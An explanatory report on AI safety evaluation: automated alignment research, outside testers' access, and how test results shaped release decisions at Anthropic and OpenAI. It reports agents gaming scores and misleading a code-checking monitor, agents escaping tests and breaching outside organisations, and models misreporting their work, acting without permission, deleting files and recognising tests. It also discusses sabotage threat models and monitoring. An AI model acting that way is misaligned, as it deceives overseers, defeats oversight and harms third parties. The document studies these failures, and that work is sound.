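Finding a failure is only half of what a developer needs. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents can also invent ways to fix one. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known problems, each in a small open model:

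- flattering the user by agreeing with a false belief
- complying with a harmful request in disguise (a jailbreak)
- obeying instructions hidden in data
- seeking power
- deception
- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- violating privacy
- reward hacking, which means exploiting a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants
- concealing uncertainty

For each problem, four "librarian" agents first surveyed the existing research. Five researcher agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a leaderboard of earlier results, chose a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing how it performed. A separate AI monitor checked the code. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, an evaluator scored it, and the agent posted the result where the others could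 build on it. The agents could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model or train on the test questions.

The score rewards improvement on several benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues compute how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method closes:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

They then took the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, the ordinary average is 40% but the geometric mean is 0, so an agent can't score well by training for only one benchmark. The evaluator also rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

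The agents made progress on all ten problems. In every case the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times the size, and the treated models scored as safer in Petri audits on almost every problem. When agents trained against a single benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. In a further test, two teams of 12 agents spent a week on open models with 32 and 72 billion parameters and reduced all ten problems at once.

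Chen and colleagues reran the system's work on reducing sycophancy, the tendency to flatter, with some of its parts removed. Removing the literature survey cut the share of the gap closed from 29.4% to 20.7%, and removing the shared forum cut it from 23.3% to 17.1%. Each figure comes from a single run, but even the complete system left most of the gap open.

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues recruited 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, each of whom had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea for a fix. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the problems, and Chen and colleagues implemented all of them. On all seven problems, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake it.

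Chen and colleagues warn against treating this as a direct comparison. The people submitted one idea and could not revise it after seeing how it did, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per problem. The agents' figure is also exaggerated because it is the highest of many noisy scores. If 150 methods were equally good and chance varied their scores with a standard deviation of about 3 points, the best would appear about 8 points better than it was. The human researchers also may not have been the strongest in the field. The experiment shows that agents with feedback beat people without it, but it is weak evidence of how the same people would have done with a week and a computer to test their ideas.

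Chen and colleagues also compared 30 new runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the human ideas made no difference. The agents cost about $4 an hour in model use, while Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost less than $1,000, not counting the chips.

The trial closest to a developer's real work used Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. After training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, the early version scored 65% on a Petri audit of the ten problems. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full training, scored 72%. The 65% probably overstates what Sonnet 5 achieved, because the early version had already received some alignment training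 and Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit score.

### Two rejected papers

Chen and colleagues chose problems with benchmarks, so the agents could see after every attempt whether they were getting closer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used questions without benchmarks. They obtained two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not made public. They gave each paper's central question to an agent, also built on Opus 4.8, and asked it to write a publishable paper. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, chips for experiments and full access to the web. The original researchers then graded the result.

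They rejected both papers, with overall marks of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they tested those ideas on small or artificial datasets, found that they didn't work, and presented this weak evidence as a discovery. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They left more than half the model budget unspent and ignored explicit instructions, including the length limit.

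The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers through dozens of rounds of revision, and no review recommended acceptance. The reviewers identified many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments.

Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues chose this method because anonymous conference review is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers, about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the two experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, and saw nearly all the same faults. They plan to test newer models, which may do better.

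Both studies used Opus 4.8, so the difference between their results probably comes from the tasks. This matters for safety research, where only some tasks give an agent a score to raise. Those tasks include repairing a known fault in a benchmark, building a practice network to a specification and improving a tool's success rate on planted flaws. An agent has no such score when it decides which danger to test for or whether a benchmark measures that danger at all.

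### How much time automation can save

Even where agents do the work well, the remaining steps limit the saving. Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. If a project takes T months, and AI does a share p of it s times faster, the new duration is

T × (1 − p + p/s)

Suppose a test takes people five months to build, as Zero Energy did, and AI works 50 times faster than people. If AI can do 80% of the work, the project takes 5 × (0.2 + 0.8/50), or about 1.1 months. If it can do only 50%, the project takes about 2.6 months.

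| Share of the project AI can do | Duration at 50 times the speed | Duration if that share took no time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 months | 2.5 months |
| 80% | 1.1 months | 1.0 month |
| 95% | 0.3 months | 0.25 months |

Once AI is 50 times faster, the steps it can't take over limit progress, and further speed hardly helps. If AI does 80% of the work, even infinite speed would save only another two or three days, while raising its share to 95% would save more than three weeks. If AI does only 50%, the project would still take about eleven weeks, as long as the gap between OpenAI's last two flagship releases.

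Laboratory trials are on that list. The novices in Hong and colleagues' trial worked for eight weeks, and the paper appeared about six months after they finished. An AI system 50 times faster than people could cut the six months to about four days. The eight weeks would remain, because the trial measured what people can do in a laboratory over that period and because cells would grow no faster. The whole process would take about two months instead of eight, which is still too slow for a model three weeks from release.

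Human baselines are also hard to speed up, because a 900-hour task takes one skilled person more than five months of full-time work, however fast the AI is. Developers can save time by having people do different tasks in parallel, but the set still takes at least as long as the longest task. They can also ask an AI model to estimate roughly how long a person would need, as METR did for its contest in training speed.

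Chen and colleagues point out that some failures may appear only when a model works by itself for days, in which case each attempted fix would need long runs to test. Their agents, by contrast, could try hundreds of ideas because each took only half an hour of training and a fixed test. Running copies in parallel gives more examples, but a failure that appears on the fourth day of a job still takes four days to see.

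Finally, a person has to sign off. A company official made Anthropic's final judgement on Mythos 5. Understanding the evidence before signing off may take days, and automation tends to lengthen this step by producing more evidence. Chen and colleagues' agents proposed 1,601 methods, and a person who spent half an hour on each would need about 20 working weeks.

Interpretability research depends less on human participants and lab work than biology evaluations or human baselines do. Steering and ablation experiments need neither, and an agent can run them thousands of times a day, so this part of the science could well speed up the most. But an agent needs a score to optimize, and the obvious one is how well it finds flaws that researchers planted in a model. It might then become very good at finding kinds of flaws that real models don't have.

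### Whether safety research would catch up

Optimists think these limits matter less than they seem, because safety research would speed up just when people need it most. OpenAI's stated aim is "using each generation of AI to help make the next one safer", with automated researchers under human supervision. Optimists argue that a model that is better at research should also be better at safety research, and that a developer's tools only need to be good enough to align the next model, which can then help align its successor. Sonnet 5's work on the stronger Opus 4.8 is a small example, although the difference in ability between them was slight.

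AI speeds up capability research as well as safety research. If both go ten times faster, a test that takes two release cycles to build will still take two release cycles. Safety research narrows the gap only if it speeds up more than capability research or gets a larger share of the effort.

The formula for the difficulty of a new test shows that a modest acceleration of capabilities can cancel a large saving in building time. If horizons double every four months, a test that takes five months to build and must last a year needs tasks about 19 times as long as today's best horizon. Cutting the building time to 1.1 months reduces the factor to about 10. But if AI also shortens the doubling time to two months, the factor rises to about 94. A doubling time of about 3.1 months is enough to bring the factor back to 19.

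METR found that Anthropic's scores on a broad index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before. If time horizons sped up by the same factor, they would double about every 2.1 months, which is already past that point.

Chen and colleagues suspect that safety research will speed up less than capability research, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get. Similarly, according to IT Brief UK, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but that alignment may not improve faster than intelligence.

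Developers have some control over the balance between testing and training. Agents at $4 an hour are not scarce, and a company could assign more of them, and more chips, to testing than to training. It could also slow development. In its statement, OpenAI asks governments to establish shared safety bars for when development should slow or stop, which would be unnecessary if automated research could be relied on to keep up.

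### Whether to trust the results

Faster research doesn't help if it produces wrong answers that nobody notices. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) describes three ways automated alignment research could fail. A misaligned AI researcher may sabotage the work. The AI and its human colleagues may fail to find a solution and know that they have failed. Or the work may look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor agents spot, so the developer wrongly believes it has succeeded. The paper focuses on the third failure, which can happen even if the AI researcher is entirely honest.

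They reason that alignment research includes tasks without a clear standard of success, many of which are hard for people to supervise. Chen and colleagues accept this point. They chose problems with benchmarks partly so that they could tell whether a fix works from a measured result rather than from open-ended human judgement. This safeguard covers only failures that have benchmarks, which excludes any that nobody has noticed yet.

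Having many AI reviewers check the same work helps less if they share a weakness. Suppose each of five reviewers misses 20% of serious errors. If their misses are unrelated, all five miss the same error about once in 3,000 cases (0.2^5). But if one error in ten is of a kind that none of them can see, and each still misses 20% overall, all five miss about 10% of errors, some 300 times as many. Adding more reviewers of the same kind cannot bring that rate below 10%.

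There is some evidence that AI agents doing research tend to propose similar ideas. Of the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed, 98% of those for sycophancy used the same basic approach, as did 95% of those for power seeking, in both cases following the dominant literature. When an AI judge accepted only unusual ideas, the agents' methods became more novel than the human ones. The best of these methods did much better than before in Petri audits of power seeking but worse in audits of sycophancy. Human researchers also follow trends, but they don't all start from the same training.

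Kirgis and colleagues' experiment is somewhat reassuring, because its AI reviewers caught many of the faults that the human experts later found. AI systems may be better at criticising research than at doing it, which would let people delegate part of the checking to them. But the papers they reviewed were plainly bad. A good-looking paper with a deep flaw is more dangerous, and neither study tested whether AI reviewers would catch one.

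Cheating is a separate problem. Chen and colleagues scanned all the agents' records and confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. In 26 of them the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it built training data that imitated the benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its code. A few cases involved more than one of these. Only one attempt reached the top three on a leaderboard, through a lucky rerun of a method that already worked. The system that searched for cheating used Opus 4.8, the same model that had done the research, so 2.4% is best read as a minimum.

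These agents were cutting corners to raise a score, and Chen and colleagues note that they weren't trying hard to avoid detection. A model that wanted its successor to be unsafe would be a more serious threat, since it could falsely report a clean audit, avoid asking the right question or ruin an experiment in a way that looks accidental. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in a simulated AI laboratory, and found no confirmed case. This result is reassuring about careless or clumsy sabotage, but it is weaker evidence about a capable model with a long-term goal, which would have every reason to work honestly whenever it suspected a test.

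## Do outside testers get the access and time they need?

People outside a company could check its safety research for sabotage or careless errors, but only if the company gives them access. A developer's staff can read the transcripts behind a test score, repeat the test and ask a colleague what went wrong, while a government official usually sees only what the company publishes. Bengio and colleagues pointed out that some of the missing information about AI risk already exists, but only the developer has it.

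In *Who checks what AI can do?* (*Science*, August 2026), Thorsten Holz argues that the most important findings about frontier AI are also the hardest to verify. In the preceding weeks, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their research models got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but says nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. His argument seems even stronger for ordinary test results, because the victims of a break-in may notice it, while a worrying score on a private test leaves no trace outside the company.

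### Days instead of weeks

Outside testing before a release is mostly voluntary. A developer invites a testing organisation and gives it access to the unreleased model through an API, which lets the testers' software send requests to the model on the company's computers. The testers run their own tasks for a fixed period, and a contract governs what they may publish. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside testers examined deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work, among other risks.

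In July 2026 some testers complained that they were getting days to study a model instead of the weeks they used to get, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Testing organisations often had to share one connection to the model, with a limit on usage.

Run times on Zero Energy, where GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours, give an idea of what this does to a result. Suppose runs on a similar test take that long, a tester has five days, and the cap allows two runs at a time. The tester can finish four runs. If the model fails all four, the 95% upper bound on its success rate is

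1 − 0.05^(1/4), or about 53%.

In three weeks the tester could finish 22 runs, and if all of them failed, the upper bound on the success rate would fall to about 13%. That schedule leaves no time for improving the prompts and tools, a step that a tester in a hurry will probably skip.

Harder tests also cost more. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a cybersecurity test built on serious, unpublished software flaws. To do that responsibly, he said, he would have to buy the flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Twenty of them would cost $1 million to $2 million, before computing costs.

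Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, says testers get short windows and limited access because companies let them in voluntarily. "As a result, you have to stay on their good side," he told Axios. The inquiry into the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents partly supports his view. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. The investigators stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

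The investigators were still short of time. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

### Four assessors inside OpenAI

In September 2026 Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same and give the evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the scope of each agreement.

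| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether its safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, two public reports |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | The internals of models, to monitor and debug training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
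| Transluce, a non-profit research lab | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with a longer follow-up intended for 2027 |

Under the terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff can work with a handful of models from early December, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' raw chains of thought. They can also review selected alignment tests, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). OpenAI must approve each team member and covers the computing costs, but doesn't pay Transluce for the work. Transluce may ask for more access. OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals.

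Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. If the redactions meaningfully affect its conclusions, Transluce may say so. It cannot publish any results about internal-only models. The full version goes to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight body of the OpenAI Foundation's board. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its users, the committee will know, but a regulator might not. This seriously limits what a regulator can learn about the risk from internal deployment.

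Apollo Research can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

Several safety researchers said this fell well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said these conversations matter because employees tell assessors what the assessors are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to people it has not already approved, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

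The critics are right about the promise, and Transluce itself says that its access is not comparable to an employee's. thezvi adds that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Still, the arrangement is better than a shared API, because a tester who can read raw reasoning and old transcripts can look for misbehaviour that a few days of fresh testing would probably not produce.

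### Anthropic's terms and METR's first findings

In October, Anthropic gave six employees of the outside evaluator METR office space, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may criticise these publicly but not reveal what they cover.

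Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, started in the lowest tier by reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. The outside check on the kind of judgement Anthropic made about Mythos 5 is therefore among the most restricted, though Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards.

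Outside testers can also depend on developers for money. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, though the company itself says pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). METR takes no payment from developers but does accept free use of their models (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*).

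The first substantial findings from deep access came from a separate METR project that began before these arrangements. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In one resulting paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, and said the public report understated how much AI development was accelerating.

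An outsider with only the public report could hardly have reached that conclusion. But the review appeared on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it assessed, and Anthropic had finished training three more models by then. It came too late to inform decisions about the July models, though it could still inform decisions about later ones.

Reviewers with less access can still find weak arguments in a company's report, but they can't discover evidence that the company left out. METR (2026) found in May that one section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it cited a staff survey that provided little evidence about the level of risk. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of the report, on terms that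 let Anthropic veto publication, though Anthropic made no redactions.

### Why developers limit access

Each outsider with access to an unreleased model adds a way for it to escape or be stolen. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that the configuration and controls in tests run by two outside partners had let its models act beyond the intended boundaries. TechRadar's *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, an opinion piece by an IT firm's technology chief, traces three of that summer's four escapes to similar mistakes by one testing company, Irregular. METR reported two security incidents of its own in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers saw nothing sensitive. These cases are a good reason to demand secure facilities, and having assessors work on the developer's premises partly addresses the concern.

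Confidentiality is harder to deal with. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from serving two developers at once. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR for this reason, but says it will generally try to share details when a question depends on them.

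ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, on why METR's evidence about the acceleration of the company's research was redacted. He said the details were commercially sensitive and might also give others "a roadmap" for going faster, and he accepted that redacting them made METR's work harder to check. The second reason has some force, since publishing a faster training method would shorten the time available for safety research everywhere. But it doesn't explain why a government body that can keep secrets shouldn't see the evidence.

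Developers also want to control when testing happens. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, says developers may engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This makes some sense, because tests of a half-finished model can mislead, but it leaves the choice with the company that wants to release the model on schedule.

### Powers in law

A legal right of access would make outside testers less dependent on developers' goodwill. The leading American developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to independent assessments, but it is voluntary and doesn't say how assessors should work.

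The European Union has gone further than this. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, which lets it evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code, and a company that refuses risks a fine. The Commission may use the power when it can't tell from a company's documents whether the company is obeying the law, or to investigate a risk to the Union as a whole. A company can't refuse an evaluation because it disliked an earlier one. But the procedure is better suited to investigating a model already on the market than to checking one in the last three weeks before release, and it may not cover a model that a company uses only in its own American offices.

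Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. If OpenAI kept releasing a flagship model every eleven weeks, four or five would come out between audits. An annual audit could reveal whether a company follows its own safety procedures, which may change slowly, but auditors couldn't examine each model in time.

### What more access would improve

Of the three conditions for a decision-relevant result, trust would gain the most. The regulator in the earlier example began with a 20% chance that a model was dangerous, could accept 5%, and saw a low test score. If q is the regulator's confidence that the testers ran the test properly, the chance that the model is dangerous becomes

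0.2 × (1 − 0.95q) / (0.2 × (1 − 0.95q) + 0.8).

| Confidence that the test was sound | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 50% | 11.6% |
| 75% | 6.7% |
| 90% | 3.5% |

The regulator needs to be about 83% sure to clear the model. An assessor who watched the test and could publish the details might well make it that confident. If the developer chose the assessor and redacted the assessor's evidence, the regulator's confidence might rise only to 75%.

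Access helps less with separating safe models from dangerous ones. A model's raw reasoning can reveal some cases where it recognised a test, and training records can show whether the developer trained it on similar tasks. But OpenAI's own researchers have all this access, and their test of whether models respect warnings still made models look worse than they are in real use. Outsiders also can't get answers from a developer that the developer doesn't have, and METR says that both its staff and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence METR saw.

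Whether access helps in time depends on when it begins. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, wrote on X that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm", because a capable misaligned model could do damage during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want to start testing during training. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers shared their most capable internal models, and METR designed the exercise to repeat at intervals instead of waiting for releases. The developers still decided what non-public information METR could disclose.

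Assessors who already have desks, computers and some knowledge of a company's systems should answer a new question faster than a team that has to negotiate access first. Six weeks of work might then fit between two flagship releases, while Apollo Research's four months would span at least one release at OpenAI's recent pace. But an early finding can inform a decision only if the company waits for it, and the terms Transluce published don't require OpenAI to wait.

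## Have test results changed decisions about training and release?

Developers have sometimes held back a model, or part of one, because of a worrying test result. The clearest cases come from Anthropic and OpenAI between May 2025 and the autumn of 2026. In the same period, models did damage outside their developers' systems before anyone had a test result that could have warned them in time to prevent it.

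### Results that came before release

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that the model met its lower weapons threshold, although it had ruled this out for every earlier model. It had not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it released the model with stronger filters against weapons questions and better protection against theft of the weights. Its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), describes this response as precautionary and provisional. Anthropic expected the filters to affect only a narrow range of topics, so it could act on an uncertain result with little disruption.

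A similar uncertainty had larger consequences for OpenAI in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, the company concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in its unreleased model Astra. A model reaches this level, the highest in OpenAI's framework, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced its conclusion the next day, 7 August, and paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards.

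After further tests removed the doubt, OpenAI declared Astra its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September. It began releasing the model two days later, but gave only a small group of testers the most advanced cyber features and planned to extend them to network defenders afterwards. OpenAI conceded that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

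The first result came almost four weeks before the release, early enough to change what the public got. But OpenAI's staff were already using Astra when the company tightened the rules, so the result came too late to affect how internal use began.

Before test results were available for GPT-5.6, the US government asked OpenAI to limit an initial preview to "trusted partners" so that there would be time to assess the model's abilities. The Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* says the public release followed on 9 July 2026, about two weeks after OpenAI announced that it was working with the government. During testing before the release, AISI found ways around the model's cyber safeguards within hours, and these worked on almost any request. OpenAI says it fixed these weaknesses before the public release. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict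 access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which Anthropic later re-released.

The most drastic decision came in late September, when OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a Wall Street Journal interview in which Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model was worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

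Alignment tests are better at comparing versions than at predicting behaviour in use, and OpenAI needed only a comparison with GPT-6 Astra here. The decision also had fairly little downside for OpenAI. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, so customers already had a strong model, and OpenAI hoped to use the same base model for further training. Sam Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users.

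No developer abandoned a line of models in these cases. Anthropic added filters, and OpenAI limited some features, waited a few weeks or skipped one version. The cases are good evidence that a test result can change a decision when the change means a few weeks' delay or fewer features, but weaker evidence about what a developer would do if responding to the result required a year's delay.

### Damage that came before the result

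Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation meant to measure risk. Hugging Face noticed the breach before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible.

OpenAI took longer to discover another breach. Its agents entered an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, and the company learned of it in August. In the meantime, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public, so the breach could not have informed that decision. The Free Press Journal, which calls the target an Australian government website, lists the breach among several episodes that OpenAI disclosed in late September, including a leak of 53 images belonging to ChatGPT users.

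Anthropic had a similar problem. On 30 July it disclosed that its models, including Mythos 5, had breached three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). Outsiders did not know about the breaches when they assessed Anthropic's June judgement that Mythos 5 fell short of the higher weapons threshold. The breaches had little bearing on biology, but they were relevant to how well Anthropic controlled the model.

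According to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*, Anthropic's model wrongly believed it was in a simulation, while OpenAI's knew what it was doing. The OpenAI case is more alarming as evidence about a model's tendencies, although the damage to the victim may be the same. Even AISI accidentally launched an attack while testing a frontier model, so moving the tests to an independent institute would not by itself remove the danger.

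Some late results still helped with the next decision. OpenAI's tests had missed misbehaviour by its long-running model, which, for example, published its work on a public website after being told to post it only internally. OpenAI closed the submission quickly, but other people had already copied the idea. The company then replayed a small set of past sessions with new safeguards, which caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything the safeguards missed to be minor. It could learn this way because only its own staff were using the model.

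### How long the pauses lasted

OpenAI paused some of its work after each discovery. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the main pause, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports the end of a later pause.

| What OpenAI stopped | What prompted it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use of its long-running model | Misbehaviour that its tests had missed | Unstated; access resumed some weeks before 20 July |
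| Reinforcement learning for models meant for release | The Hugging Face attack | 2 weeks |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The attack and Astra's cyber ability | Up to about 5½ weeks, ending on 28 August |
| Training of its most capable models | A research model's access to the internet on 20 September | At most about 1½ weeks, ending on 1 October |

The third figure assumes that the hold began on 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents. Anthropic also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

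These pauses were short compared with the time it takes to build better tests. AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy, nearly four times the longest pause in the table, which lasted 5½ weeks. If time horizons double every four months, halting all progress for 5½ weeks would have delayed only a 25% increase. OpenAI halted far less than all progress, since other training continued at a smaller scale, and it still launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November after the September pause.

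OpenAI used most of the time to improve containment. It isolated the computers where models run code, cut more of them off from the internet and extended its monitoring. In the new system, detectors check the model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. Staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, a larger lasting expense than any of the pauses.

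OpenAI built at least one new test during the summer. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which its agents had attacked Hugging Face and added tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is weaker evidence of better behaviour if Astra can tell when it is being tested, and 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that researchers found it could do so about half the time.

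### Is release still the important barrier?

These incidents support Marius Hobbhahn's claim that external deployment is no longer the important barrier for harm. The Hugging Face attack and the breaches Anthropic disclosed all happened during tests, so a check just before release could not have prevented them. OpenAI says later testing indicates that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have stopped the Hugging Face attack. If so, customers were using a better-protected system than the company's own researchers were. But OpenAI is judging its own products and has an interest in reassuring customers.

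The rules were also weaker inside the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the company deploys a model rated "High", but requires them during development only if the model reaches "Critical". Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, and it took no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The models that did attack were below that level, so the framework didn't require safeguards during their development. They still did serious damage because they went beyond their task and were poorly contained.

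OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its document for meeting legal duties in California and the European Union, has a similar gap. Its risk assessments cover externally deployed models, but they cover internal ones only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around human oversight.

Hobbhahn's claim is less convincing about misuse. AISI's quick success against GPT-5.6's safeguards would have mattered far more if OpenAI had already opened the model to everyone, because criminals can't exploit a weakness in a model they can't use. Limiting Astra's cyber features at release was a sensible response to that risk, though it did nothing about what the model might do inside OpenAI. Accidents can also become more common after release because more people use the model. Several GPT-5.6 users reported that it had deleted files without permission, though an OpenAI employee said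 such cases were very rare and resulted from unsafe settings.

Most of the tests in the successful cases came shortly before release, early enough to guard against misuse but too late to guard against accidents during training.

### Safety cases before training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Safety-critical industries have historically used safety cases, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of ability.

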